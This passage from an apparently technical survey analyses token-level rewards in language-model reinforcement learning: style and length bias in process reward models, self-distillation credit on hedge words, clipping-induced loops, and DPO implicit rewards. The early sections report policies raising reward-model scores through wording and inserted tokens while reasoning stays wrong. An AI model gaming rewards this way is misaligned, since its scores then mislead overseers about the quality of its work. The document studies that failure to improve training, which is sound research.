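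Tiwari and colleagues call the remaining 0.226 the content component, but this doesn't mean the reasoning became more correct. The policy still got almost everything wrong on AIME 2024, and the paper gives no accuracy for the AIME 2025 solutions. Rephrasing also leaves some surface features in place, such as the number of steps and the order of the equations, so the true share from style could be larger than 43%.

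It could also be smaller, because rephrasing may lower the score of any text by making it less like the PRM's training data. The paper doesn't report scores for rephrased solutions from the untrained policy, which would have controlled for this. If rephrasing had lowered those scores by 0.05, the loss specific to the trained policy would be 0.119, or 30% of the gain.

Tiwari and colleagues did test rephrasing on ordinary solutions, with quite different results. They used GPT-4o to alter solutions from ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions with marked errors, and measured the average change in score:

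| Change | Skywork 7B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Made wordier | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Made more concise | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.45 | −0.85 |
| False assumption added | −0.15 | −0.78 |

The loss of 0.169 after training is about eight times the 0.02 drop in the larger Skywork PRM's scores after rephrasing. Training could explain the difference, because ordinary rewording may rarely affect the phrases that a PRM overrates, whereas training samples many wordings and reinforces those that score well. A PRM can therefore appear insensitive to style in a rephrasing test and still reward style during training.

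However, the ProcessBench test used the 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, while the training run used the 1.5-billion-parameter one, which may always have been more sensitive to wording. In another experiment, Tiwari and colleagues took flawed AIME 2025 solutions and added 100 tokens chosen to raise the score. This raised the smaller PRM's average score from 0.305 to 0.924, but the larger one's only from 0.320 to 0.377. The added tokens were mostly formatting and connectives such as "Therefore". Running the ProcessBench test on the smaller PRM would show whether training was responsible.

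A lay summary of *Reward Under Attack* on the ICML website compares current PRMs to fluency detectors, which seems too strong. Both PRMs lowered their scores sharply when the numbers in a question changed, even though the solution stayed exactly as fluent. The paper is also inconsistent about some of these tests. For solutions paired with an unrelated question, the text gives a typical drop of about 0.8 for Skywork and almost none for Qwen, but the table of averages gives drops of 0.20 and 0.32.

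### Faulty scores or misplaced credit

The relevance of these two training runs to token rewards depends on how the scores were assigned to tokens. Tiwari and colleagues define a single score for each solution, report using it as the reward during training, and describe no separate credit for each step. If there was none, GRPO would have given the same credit to every token in a solution.

On that reading, the source of reward was faulty in these runs, and faithful token rewards would still have gone to the empty sentence and to the wording that the Skywork PRM scored highly. In Cheng and colleagues' example of summed scores, by contrast, the PRM had correctly identified the wrong steps, but the return from each step misled the policy.

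### Longer steps and higher scores

The length of each step can affect the score, as well as the number of steps. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) lengthened each step of existing solutions, either by repeating it or by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite it in more words. They checked 300 of the rewritten sentences by hand and found that 95.3% kept their meaning. The PRM consistently gave the longer steps higher scores.

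Scoring a solution by its lowest step score doesn't protect against this bias. If the steps score 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9, and a wordier version of the middle step scores 0.5, the solution's score rises from 0.4 to 0.5 with no change in the reasoning.

The result seems to conflict with the small drops that Tiwari and colleagues found for wordier solutions. However, Tiwari's group measured one score for the whole solution, while Zheng and colleagues compared individual steps, and the two studies used different PRMs and solutions. The bias may therefore be common but not present in every PRM.

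Zheng and colleagues' correction, also called CoLD, combines the PRM with a small second model, the bias estimator, whose output they train to follow step length:

corrected score = r × σ(b) − c × σ(b) − α × length

Here r is the PRM's score, b is the bias estimator's output, and c and α set the strength of the correction. In the full version, Zheng and colleagues train both models together and penalise any correlation between r and length. They also add noise to the bias estimator's input to make it harder for the estimator to learn what the step means.

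Despite its name, the bias estimator doesn't always lower the scores of long steps. The first two terms equal σ(b) × (r − c). Suppose c is 0.5 and two steps both have r = 0.9, with σ(b) at 0.6 for the short step and 0.8 for the long one. The short step gets 0.24 and the long one 0.32, so the long step still scores higher until the last term, a plain length penalty, reverses the order. The published results fit this. Here the PRM chose the best of 16 solutions from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, ranking them by their lowest step score:

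| Version | MATH500 accuracy (%) | MATH500 length | GSM-Plus accuracy (%) | GSM-Plus length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original PRM | 44.8 | 555.7 | 71.0 | 324.6 |
| Length penalty only | 44.8 | 495.1 | 71.5 | 300.1 |
| Joint training and bias estimator, no penalty | 48.2 | 494.9 | 73.2 | 237.4 |
| Full correction | 49.2 | 313.2 | 73.8 | 202.5 |

On MATH500, joint training with the bias estimator accounts for most of the gain in accuracy, and the length penalty for most of the reduction in length once the other parts are in place. The penalty's effect alone is less clear, because the main results list its accuracy as 44.8%, as in the table, but the ablation lists 43.2%. Both figures appear beside the same average, which is consistent only with 44.8%.

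The test design also explains part of the drop in length. Of the 16 candidates for each question, eight are original solutions and eight are longer variants with the same meaning. A PRM can cut the average length just by choosing an original over its longer variant, but accuracy improves only if it picks a different underlying solution.

Accuracy rose less, by 0.2 to 1.9 points, with solutions from two weaker models. Zheng and colleagues also applied a version of their method without joint training to existing PRMs. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and the Llama solutions, MATH500 accuracy rose from 45.0% to 49.0%. With EurusPRM and solutions from MetaMath-Mistral-7B, it fell from 43.2% to 42.0%, although the chosen solutions were shorter. Some of the longer solutions were evidently better, so removing a preference for length can also remove useful information.

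Training puts more pressure on a PRM than choosing among finished solutions does, because the policy can adapt to the scores. Zheng and colleagues ran one training experiment, using GRPO and ReasonFlux-PRM with and without their correction. They report higher accuracy on MATH500 and shorter responses with the correction, but show the result only in a chart. The correction penalises length directly, so it should shorten responses whether or not the PRM has become better at finding wrong steps.

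## Hedging and connective words in self-distillation

On-policy self-distillation computes token rewards by comparing the policy's own probabilities with and without a correct solution in the prompt. Much of the signal falls on words such as "Wait" and "Therefore", even though the method doesn't use a PRM, which can overrate wording because it learned its scores from labelled examples.

This case shows that token-level rewards can favour the wrong words even when there is no reward model for the policy to game. Faithfulness to a reward model therefore doesn't apply, and the remaining question is whether the rewards locate the error.

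### One model as student and teacher

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, introduced a method they call OPSD in January 2026. The student sees only the problem and writes a solution. The teacher is a frozen copy of the starting model with a longer prompt, which contains the problem, a reference solution and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way. The teacher writes nothing. It only gives a probability to each token of the student's solution, and the gap in log-probability is the token reward:

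token reward = log p_teacher(token) − log p_student(token)

Here are some invented probabilities:

| Token | Student | Teacher | Token reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct digit | 0.90 | 0.99 | +0.10 |
| Wrong digit | 0.50 | 0.05 | −2.30 |
| "Wait" | 0.20 | 0.02 | −2.30 |

The penalty on the wrong digit is justified because the teacher has the right answer in its prompt. But a model that has the answer is also unlikely to stop and reconsider, so "Wait" gets the same penalty.

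In their main experiments, Zhao and colleagues compare the two models on every possible next token, not just the one the student wrote. At each position, training reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a sum over the vocabulary that is zero when the two models agree:

KL = Σ_v p_teacher(v) × log( p_teacher(v) / p_student(v) )

Both versions train the student to imitate the informed model, including its phrasing. The student won't have the solution at test time, so the phrasing may be easier to copy than the knowledge. Misplaced credit also doesn't cancel out, as it does with full returns, because each position's gap affects only that position.

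### Style words and mathematical words

Zhao and colleagues measured the average divergence on two lists of words in solutions to 10 problems. The style list includes "maybe", "wait" and "therefore", and the maths list includes "prime" and "denominator". In the setup they chose for training, where only the teacher has Qwen3's "thinking mode" switched on, the results were:

| Model | Style | Maths | Other |
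|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.79 | 0.06 | 0.25 |

The difference in mode explains only part of this. When both models were in the same mode, the style figure was still between 0.42 and 0.68, and the maths figure was at most 0.12.

Five months later, Pan, Tao and colleagues (2026) found a similar imbalance on mathematics problems in *RLCSD*. They averaged the absolute value of the token reward over each response. The mean was 0.263 for style tokens and 0.083 for task tokens, about a threefold difference, and the two distributions barely overlapped.

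These figures depend on how Pan and colleagues sorted the vocabulary. Their rules apply in order, and the first match decides:

1. Blank space counts as style.
2. Digits, operators and LaTeX commands count as task tokens, as do about 30 mathematical words such as "factor" and "sqrt".
3. Punctuation and line breaks count as style.
4. A list of connectives, hedges and common function words counts as style.
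5. Everything else is neutral and enters neither average.

The style group therefore mixes words like "the" and "of" with "if", "or" and "no", any of which can change what a step claims. Zhao and colleagues' lists have similar problems, with "small" under style and "smaller" under maths.

"Wait" is the most important doubtful case. In "so x = 3. Wait, x could also be −3", it begins a correction, so a large reward on it might be right. After a sound step, the same word may only add length. Averaging the absolute values of the rewards combines these two cases and hides whether the teacher raised or lowered the word's probability.

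A low average on task tokens is not necessarily a fault. After "2 + 2 =", both models will give "4" a probability close to 1, so the gap between them is close to zero. Most digits in a solution are this predictable. Even a signal that located errors perfectly could have a small mean, with very large values on only a few wrong digits. So although style words take up a large share of the measured signal, it may still locate the errors.

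### Scores that rise anyway

OPSD can improve results despite this imbalance. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with OPSD for 100 steps, and its average score on three mathematics competitions rose from 37.1% to 42.5%, compared with 37.7% for GRPO's best checkpoints. They capped large divergences in these runs to limit the influence of style words.

Pan and colleagues got weaker results from OPSD, with the same kind of cap. They tested it on mathematics and on "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which some characters always tell the truth, the others always lie, and the solver has to work out which are which. The table gives average accuracy in per cent:

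| Method | 1.7B, maths | 1.7B, puzzles | 8B, maths | 8B, puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3 model | 51.9 | 47.6 | 76.6 | 59.6 |
| GRPO | 55.1 | 53.1 | 78.6 | 66.0 |
| OPSD | 52.6 | 50.3 | 77.3 | 59.0 |
| RLCSD | 56.5 | 60.5 | 79.1 | 69.3 |

With the smaller model, OPSD gained 2.7 points on the puzzles, about half of GRPO's gain. Someone who compared OPSD only with the original model would conclude that the token rewards were working. With the larger model, OPSD scored slightly below the original.

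The 2.7-point figure is uncertain. Accuracy rose on puzzles with 9 and 10 characters but fell slightly on those with 4 to 8 and with 11, and each of the three harder sets has only 100 questions. Pan and colleagues also measured the style imbalance on mathematics, not on these puzzles, so the link between the imbalance and the puzzle scores is an inference.

The two groups also used different settings. Zhao and colleagues trained on responses of up to 1,024 tokens with the student's thinking mode off, while Pan and colleagues allowed 16,384 tokens with thinking on. OPSD may suit the first setup better.

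### Shorter responses and fewer hedges

In Pan and colleagues' mathematics runs, responses got shorter during training under OPSD and three related methods, while response length stayed stable under GRPO. The reward also dropped sharply under OPSD and one of the three related methods.

Pan and colleagues attribute the shortening to "privilege-induced style drift". A model with the solution in its prompt writes shorter, more assertive text with fewer exploratory hedges, and shifts probability towards formatting and discourse markers. The student learns this style without having the solution that justified it.

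Here training suppresses hedges, whereas the misplaced rewards in the Berlin Wall example favoured one. Some of these hedges are warranted, because a student that is unsure of a step benefits from writing "maybe" and checking it. The evidence that training suppresses hedges is indirect and comes mainly from the shorter responses and from Pan and colleagues' description of how the hinted model writes. The 0.263 and 0.083 are averages of absolute values, so they don't show the direction of the effect.

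Shorter responses are not always worse. *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, GRPO's responses more than doubled in length during training, while two self-distillation methods produced shorter programs and scored higher. Losing hedges probably matters most on long problems where the policy has to detect its own mistakes.

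### Cancelling the shared style with a wrong hint

If any worked solution in the prompt makes the teacher more direct, a wrong solution should do so too. RLCSD, the method in the last row of the table, uses this to separate style from correctness:

1. The policy writes eight responses to a problem, and a program checks the final answers. Groups that are all right or all wrong are discarded, since GRPO learns nothing from them.
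2. The teacher receives a correct solution and gives a probability to each token of the response under review.
3. The teacher then receives a wrong response from the same group, under an identical prompt that also calls it the reference solution. This happens with four wrong responses in turn, never including the one under review, and the method averages the four probabilities.
4. The contrast is the log-probability with the correct hint minus the log of that average. The student's own probability cancels out.

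Suppose the teacher gives "Wait" a probability of 0.02 with the correct hint and 0.025 with wrong hints. For the wrong digit, the figures are 0.05 and 0.60, because some of the wrong hints contain the same mistake:

| Token | Reward from the correct hint alone | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait" | −2.30 | −0.22 |
| Wrong digit | −2.30 | −2.48 |

The two penalties were equal, but now the one on the digit is about eleven times as large.

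RLCSD squeezes each contrast value into the range from −0.5 to +0.5 and adds it to GRPO's advantage, which comes from checking the final answer. If the sum has the opposite sign to that advantage, RLCSD sets it to zero. In a response with an advantage of −1, "Wait" gets −1.09 and the wrong digit gets −1.48. With the correct hint alone, both would get −1.47. Only 20% to 30% of tokens have a large enough contrast to be adjusted.

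One wrong hint isn't enough, because a teacher given one mistake may not favour a different mistake in the response under review. Pan and colleagues tested the worst case by having a language model pick the least similar wrong hint for each wrong response. The average contrast then had the wrong sign in 51% of responses. With several randomly chosen hints, this fell to under 8%.

The best evidence for the contrast comes from runs on Qwen3-4B that kept the rest of each method unchanged. RLSD is an earlier method that scales GRPO's advantage by the gap between teacher and student:

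| Method | Maths, correct hint only | Maths, with contrast | Puzzles, correct hint only | Puzzles, with contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPSD | 76.2 | 77.2 | 61.9 | 62.8 |
| RLSD | 75.8 | 77.2 | 66.8 | 66.9 |
| RLCSD | 74.8 | 78.4 | 61.5 | 68.2 |

The contrast helped RLCSD far more than the other two methods. Without it, RLCSD did worse than plain GRPO, which scored 77.0 on maths and 63.1 on the puzzles. Both versions of RLCSD adjust the same GRPO advantage in the same way, so the difference comes from the token signal. Adding the contrast to RLSD and RLCSD also made their maths responses shrink less.

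But RLCSD's lead over GRPO depends on several of its parts. Pan and colleagues removed four other design choices one at a time, including the use of several wrong hints and the anchoring to GRPO's advantage. Each version scored below GRPO on maths, at 75.7 to 76.8. The paper doesn't report the spread across training runs for these comparisons, so differences of about a point may be noise.

The cancellation is also incomplete. In the main experiments, the correct hints are solutions from the dataset, while the wrong hints are the policy's own responses. The surrounding prompt is identical, but the hints may differ in style, and subtraction can't remove that difference. RLCSD also allows one of the policy's correct responses to be used as the correct hint, which should give a closer match. Pan and colleagues report only that the gap between style and task tokens shrank substantially.

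A similar imbalance may arise when the teacher is a separate model that receives no hint, and contrasting hints can't help there. Pan and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with two different teachers. With a heavily post-trained instruction model, the largest divergences were mostly on tokens such as "The", "Thus" and paragraph breaks. With a teacher closer in style to the student, they were mostly on digits, symbols and words such as "subsets". The instruction model was better at mathematics, averaging 34.9% against 32.5%, but its student reached only 15.7%, while the other teacher's student reached 20.7%. Two teachers are too few to show that style caused the difference between the students.

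### Clipping and why it can backfire

Zhao and colleagues used a simpler remedy. The KL divergence sums one term for each possible token, and their method caps every term at a fixed threshold before summing. This keeps large terms, which they found mostly on style words, from dominating the sum. On Qwen3-1.7B, the cap prevented a collapse in accuracy during the first 100 steps. Zhao and colleagues did not tune the threshold, and they warn that longer training can still lead to collapse.

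*When Clipping Reverses Correction* (Huang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) showed that the cap can push the student away from the teacher. (This is a different group from the one that applied attention weights to DPO.) A capped term is a constant, so it no longer pulls the student's probability for that token towards the teacher's. The other terms still push their own tokens up, and because probabilities sum to 1, the capped token loses probability.

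Let p be the teacher's probability for a token, q the student's, and P the teacher's total probability on all tokens below the cap. One training step moves the token's logit in proportion to

- p − q with no cap,
- p − P × q with the cap, if the token's own term is below it,
- −P × q with the cap, if the token's own term is above it.

The last expression is always negative. Take the final token of the year in the Berlin Wall response, where "9" is right and "7" is wrong. Suppose the student gives each a probability of 0.50, and the teacher, with the answer in its prompt, gives 0.98 and 0.02. The usual threshold is 0.05:

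| Token | Term in the KL sum | Update with no cap | Update with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "9" (right) | 0.66, capped at 0.05 | +0.48 | −0.01 |
| "7" (wrong) | −0.06 | −0.48 | +0.01 |

The cap turns this strong, well-placed correction into training that slightly favours the wrong year. It applies to any large term, whether for a style word or for the one digit that matters, and a term is large where the teacher is confident and the student is not.

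Huang and colleagues then trained four pairs of Qwen3-4B models for 200 steps. The two runs in each pair differed only in the cap, and the pairs differed in whether student and teacher had thinking mode on. The capped runs produced 25 to 450 times as many responses that ended in endless repetition. On AIME 2025, the final results in per cent were:

| Thinking mode (student / teacher) | Accuracy, capped | Accuracy, uncapped | Loops, capped | Loops, uncapped |
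|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off / on | 54.4 | 57.2 | 19.2 | 0.8 |
| Off / off | 60.0 | 60.8 | 6.1 | 1.1 |
| On / on | 45.8 | 51.7 | 30.3 | 1.1 |
| On / off | 2.2 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 1.7 |

A cap meant to limit the influence of connectives left some policies stuck repeating them. In the first pair, which uses Zhao and colleagues' combination of modes, most of the early loops repeated an arrow meaning "implies". In the third, they often repeated an equation or a phrase such as "Let me compute:".

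The measurements fit the mechanism. By the end of training, at points where a phrase was being repeated for the first time, 71% to 84% of the probability that the teacher assigned to ending the repetition was on capped tokens. However, the proof covers only a single position with a fixed set of capped tokens, and each setting had only one run with the cap and one without.

Removing the cap did not make OPSD work in these runs. At step 200, all eight trained models scored below the original model's 64.5%. The uncapped run in the last row scored zero because it stopped closing its thinking section, so the scoring program had no answer to read. At step 25, the capped run was ahead of the uncapped run in all four pairs. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that the cap helps early on, with the loops building up later.

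Some of the OPSD baseline's poor results in Pan and colleagues' comparison may come from its cap of 0.05 rather than from the style words. The baseline used that cap with thinking on for both models, a combination that often led to looping in Huang and colleagues' runs.

### Credit for words that would fit any problem

Shen and colleagues examined a related weakness in May 2026. In their setting, the teacher's prompt contains feedback, which may be a correct answer, test results or an error message. Write x for the problem, s for the response so far, y for the next token and z for the feedback. If the model's probabilities with and without feedback are consistent with each other, the rule for joint probabilities gives

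P(y | x, s, z) × P(z | x, s) = P(z | x, s, y) × P(y | x, s)

Dividing and taking logarithms turns the token reward into

log P(y | x, s, z) − log P(y | x, s) = log P(z | x, s, y) − log P(z | x, s)

The right-hand side measures how much easier the token makes it to predict the feedback. Over a whole response, these changes add up to the pointwise mutual information between the response and the feedback. Consistency is an assumption that training does not guarantee.

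A token can make the feedback easier to predict even if it has nothing to do with the problem. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, a program that manipulates binary strings, the phrase "To solve this problem efficiently" and the word "import" got about as much reward as the choice of algorithm. Self-distillation favours filler in this example but discourages hedges in Pan and colleagues' account, so it doesn't push all style words in the same direction.

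Their correction, CREDIT, keeps the response and the feedback but replaces the problem with another one from the same batch. It then subtracts a fraction λ of the teacher's log-probability under that other problem:

corrected reward = token reward − λ × log p_teacher(token | other problem, text so far, feedback)

With λ at 0.1, if the teacher gives a filler word a probability of 0.5 under the other problem, the word gains 0.07. A word such as "swap", with a probability of 0.001 there, gains 0.69. The correction therefore favours words specific to this problem, including wrong ones. Both the wrong year, 1987, and the correct one, 1989, would be unlikely in an answer about photosynthesis, so only the original token reward can distinguish them. RLCSD compares right and wrong solutions to the same problem, so its contrast bears more directly on the error.

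Shen and colleagues compared CREDIT with SDPO, the same self-distillation method without the correction, on four science subjects and a tool-use task:

| Average score (%) | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-3-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.5 | 30.4 |
| GRPO | 58.4 | 54.6 |
| SDPO | 66.0 | 63.8 |
| CREDIT | 67.0 | 68.2 |

SDPO beat GRPO by 7.6 and 9.2 points with the generic credit still in place, a much larger gain than OPSD made on the puzzles. Token rewards can therefore be useful overall even when some of the reward goes to filler. Correcting the generic credit added 1.0 and 4.4 points. Over half of the 4.4 came from biology, where OLMo's score rose from 42.0% to 54.1%, with a margin of error of more than 11 points on each score.

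On LiveCodeBench, CREDIT raised accuracy from 48.1% to 49.8%. Scores were highest with λ between 0.05 and 0.1 and fell steadily above that. Shen and colleagues found that a strong correction weakened the learning signal and made the policy more generic, which weakened the signal further.

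## Token rewards taken from a model's own probabilities

As in self-distillation, comparing two models' probabilities gives a reward for every token when a policy has learned from human preferences through direct preference optimisation (DPO). The comparison is between the trained policy and the model it started from, called the reference model. Researchers call the reward implicit because neither model outputs a score.

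### A score that is already a sum

The derivation starts from the earlier formula for the best policy π under a drift penalty of strength β, which is π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(R/β) / Z(x). Solving for R, and then writing the response's probability as a product of token probabilities, gives

R = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

R = Σ_t β log [π(y_t | s_t) / π_ref(y_t | s_t)] + β log Z(x)

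Here x is the prompt, y is the response and Z is the rescaling factor. Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt. Each term of the sum is a token reward, and the rewards are return-preserving.

Suppose the reference model writes 1989 or 1987 with equal probability, the two responses score 1.0 and 0.6, and β is 0.2. The best policy then writes 1989 about 88% of the time. The token reward is 0.2 × log(0.88/0.50) = +0.11 for 1989 and 0.2 × log(0.12/0.50) = −0.29 for 1987. The two rewards differ by 0.4, the same as the difference between the scores.

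Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show what each term measures:

β log [π(y_t | s_t) / π_ref(y_t | s_t)] = r_t + V(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t)

V(s) is the value of the text so far under the best policy, including the drift penalty. This is potential-based shaping with V as the potential. Each term depends only on the text up to its own token, so PPO can safely drop past rewards, which it can't do when rewards are attention shares. If the wrong year made a later contradiction hard to avoid, it would also lose credit immediately, whereas prefix scores might drop only at the contradiction.

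All this holds for the exact best policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that implicit rewards can represent any reward function that fits the preference formula, including one that adds 0.5 for a header. Each training pair constrains only the sums of the two responses' token rewards, so DPO, like an ordinary reward model, can fit a pair by rewarding the header instead of the year.

On text from the reference model, the average implicit reward is negative whenever the two models differ (−0.09 in the example). A correct token can therefore have a negative reward, so zero is not a neutral point and only comparisons between tokens are informative.

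### RTO and PRIME

Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, use these rewards in Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO). They first train a DPO model, then run PPO with the reward

r_t = β₁ log [π_dpo(y_t | s_t) / π_ref(y_t | s_t)] − β₂ log [π(y_t | s_t) / π_ref(y_t | s_t)]

The second term is the usual drift penalty on the policy π. The last token also gets a score from a small ordinary reward model. Zhong and colleagues say this score helps prevent extremely long or short responses. A small error in every ratio could cause these extremes, because an excess of 0.01 per token adds 5 points over 500 tokens.

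They trained a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, and moved the rewards around to see what mattered. The table gives win rates in per cent, adjusted for length on AlpacaEval 2 and for style on Arena-Hard:

| Version | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 19.47 | 16.2 |
| RTO, all rewards moved to the end | 21.09 | 13.1 |
| RTO, each sentence's rewards moved to its end | 23.77 | 19.0 |
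| RTO | 27.00 | 20.3 |
| RTO, total reset to the ordinary reward model's score | 27.52 | 19.2 |

RTO also matched PPO's performance with about an eighth of the data. The last row does about as well as RTO, so the gain doesn't depend on changing the total reward. But with full, undiscounted returns, moving these rewards to the end would not change the average update. The differences must therefore come from less noise, easier learning for the value model, or the GAE setting of λ = 0.95, which gives nearby rewards more weight. If the GAE setting is the cause, the implicit rewards may be steering the policy directly, including towards any wording they overrate.

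Adjustment reduced the lead over PPO from 9.6 to 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and from 5.8 to 4.1 on Arena-Hard, so length and style may account for between a fifth and a third of the raw gain. Zhong and colleagues don't include a version with uniform or shuffled credit, so it is unclear how much of the rest depends on which tokens get the reward.

PRIME (Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards) applies the same ratio without labels for individual steps. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME keeps updating the implicit reward model during training, using only labels for the final outcome. It combines the resulting token-level returns with the outcome reward and compares each response with the others in its group. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) reports that PRIME works only when the outcome is either right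 or wrong. That paper's method learns a reward for each of an agent's actions from pairs of better and worse episodes, with an earlier copy of the policy as the reference model.

A related experiment shows that a model can rank whole responses well whether or not its token rewards are sensible. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trained implicit process reward models on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each, and used them to choose among solutions to new problems. Leaving out the reference model did not hurt accuracy, but it changes the token rewards substantially, because each reward is then β times the log of the token's probability. If the reward model and the reference model both give a correct but unusual number a probability of 0.05, its ratio-based reward is zero. Without the reference model, its reward is −3.0β, lower than that of many wrong tokens.

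### Three edited summaries

The case for using implicit rewards to find errors began with a small demonstration. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small language model, with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. They took a correct summary, inserted false details, and coloured each token by its implicit reward. In the main example, a job applicant asks about an offer of $38,000 for an entry-level position, and the edited summary changes these to "250k" and "management position". The rewards for both errors stood out, while those for the other words stayed similar. In two more examples, the rewards for "busted knee" and "iPhone" stood out.

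This evidence consists of three summaries, and Rafailov and colleagues call it qualitative and ask for a larger study. An implicit reward depends only on the text so far, so every token before the first edit must have the same reward in both versions. This guarantees part of the contrast, and the informative comparison is with the words after that edit. The inserted details are also conspicuous. Without a control that inserts a true but equally surprising detail, we can't tell whether the rewards differ because the details are false or because they are surprising.

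The same paper found that searching harder for text with a high implicit reward eventually made the summaries worse. It used beam search, which extends several candidate texts at once and keeps the most probable ones. According to the paper's derivation, this amounts to searching for high reward. Keeping five candidates raised the win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10–15%, as judged by GPT-4. With more than five, the summaries became far longer and won less often. In one example with 20 candidates, the model finished its summary and then began copying out the post. Summaries from a PPO-trained model also got longer and worse with more than two candidates, so the problem is not limited to DPO.

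### Localised credit in prompted policies

In October 2025, Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, tested whether a prompt alone could produce localised credit. They gave an instruction-tuned model a short user profile, such as "morning", and compared its token probabilities with those under an empty profile. They then swapped a word that conflicts with the profile for one that fits, and measured how much the log-ratio changed at each position:

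D_j = | log-ratio with the conflicting word − log-ratio with the fitting word |

They expressed each D_j as a Z-score, the number of standard deviations above the sentence's average:

| Profile | Swapped words | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian | chicken / tofu | 2.69 | 3.69 |
| Cold climate | beach / mountains | 1.78 | 1.01 |
| Cold climate | surf / ski | 3.31 | 2.86 |
| Morning | spaghetti / pancakes | 4.26 | 3.13 |
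| Favours stricter gun control | less / more | 2.09 | 1.77 |

Blair and Larson report that the largest values fall on the swapped words. This extends the earlier finding to two more models, but with only four sentence pairs and no preference training. The measure is also biased towards a positive result, because D_j is zero by construction at every position before the first swap, which lowers the average and makes the swapped word stand out. The absolute value removes the sign, so a high Z-score shows that the profile matters at that word but not that the conflicting word has the lower reward. The search method that this test supports also differs from the test, because it uses the log-probability under the profile without subtracting the reference.

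### Why implicit reward models depend on particular words

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares implicit reward models with ordinary ones, which it calls explicit. Both start from the same language model and train on the same preference pairs with the same loss. The explicit model computes its score from the network's internal state after the whole response, while the implicit model uses the log-ratio.

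They worked out how one training step on a preference pair changes the score of a different response. In the explicit model, the score rises if the model's internal state for that response is closer to its state for the chosen response than to its state for the rejected one. These states tend to encode meaning, so a response that expresses the chosen response's meaning in different words can also score higher. In the implicit model, the change also depends on whether the responses contain the same tokens.

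One-word answers show why. Suppose the chosen answer is "Yes" and the rejected one is "No", and the internal states stay fixed. A training step raises the logit of "Yes", lowers that of "No" by the same amount, and leaves all other logits alone. Because probabilities must sum to 1, the log-probability of every word also falls by the average change in logits, here 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3:

| Answer | Probability before the step | Change in logit | Change in log-probability |
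|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" (chosen) | 0.5 | +1 | +0.7 |
| "No" (rejected) | 0.2 | −1 | −1.3 |
| "Sure" | 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 |
| "Nope" | 0.1 | 0 | −0.3 |

The changes are first-order and in units of the step size. "Sure" loses reward even though it means the same as the chosen answer, and it loses the same amount as "Nope". Both started with a reward of zero, so their rewards stay equal however long training continues.

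Razin and colleagues prove this in general for one-token responses with fixed internal states. An implicit model that fits its training pairs perfectly has an accuracy of exactly 50% on pairs of unseen tokens, counting a tie as half correct. With enough training, an explicit model correctly ranks every new pair that the widest-margin dividing line between the training pairs' internal states would rank correctly. Both assumptions are restrictive, but the experiments drop them by training all the parameters on longer responses.

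### Rewording and other shifts

In the most controlled experiment, prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Razin and colleagues wrote four agreeing responses as the chosen ones and four disagreeing responses as the rejected ones, then trained explicit and implicit reward models from four small language models. Both types reached 100% accuracy on the original wordings. On paraphrases, the explicit models still scored 100%, while the implicit models scored 2.2% on training prompts and 1.9% on new ones, meaning they almost always preferred the paraphrased disagreement. However, there were only eight training responses, which made the wording unusually easy to memorise.

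They then used larger datasets and six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For models trained on UltraFeedback chats, the token-level shift consisted of paraphrases and French and Spanish translations of test responses, and the domain shift consisted of mathematics and code. For models trained on RewardMATH, a mathematics dataset, the token-level shift was a different set of mathematics problems, and the domain shift was chat and code. Average accuracy in per cent was:

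| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same distribution | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Token-level shift | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Domain shift | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | Same distribution | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Token-level shift | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Domain shift | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The explicit models scored higher on reworded chats, but rewording lowered their score by 8.7 points and the implicit models' score by only 4.4. The explicit models had already led on the original test set. Razin and colleagues argue that this test set is close to a token-level shift, since its responses resemble the training responses in meaning but use different words. That is plausible, but it means the chat results don't isolate the effect of rewording. The drop in mathematics, from 97.2% to 51.5%, is much larger, though the new problems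 came from another benchmark and may differ in more than wording.

The implicit models were almost 10 points better when they moved from chat to mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues do not establish why. They were also slightly better, at 99.3% against 98.0%, at recognising Hamiltonian cycles (routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start), yet they could not generate a single correct one. This result counts against the theory that implicit models rank badly because they must also learn to write good answers.

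In another control, Razin and colleagues trained explicit models on the internal states at every token, not only the last, and the models kept their advantage. Scoring unfinished text therefore doesn't explain the gap.

### Finding an error and recognising it in other words

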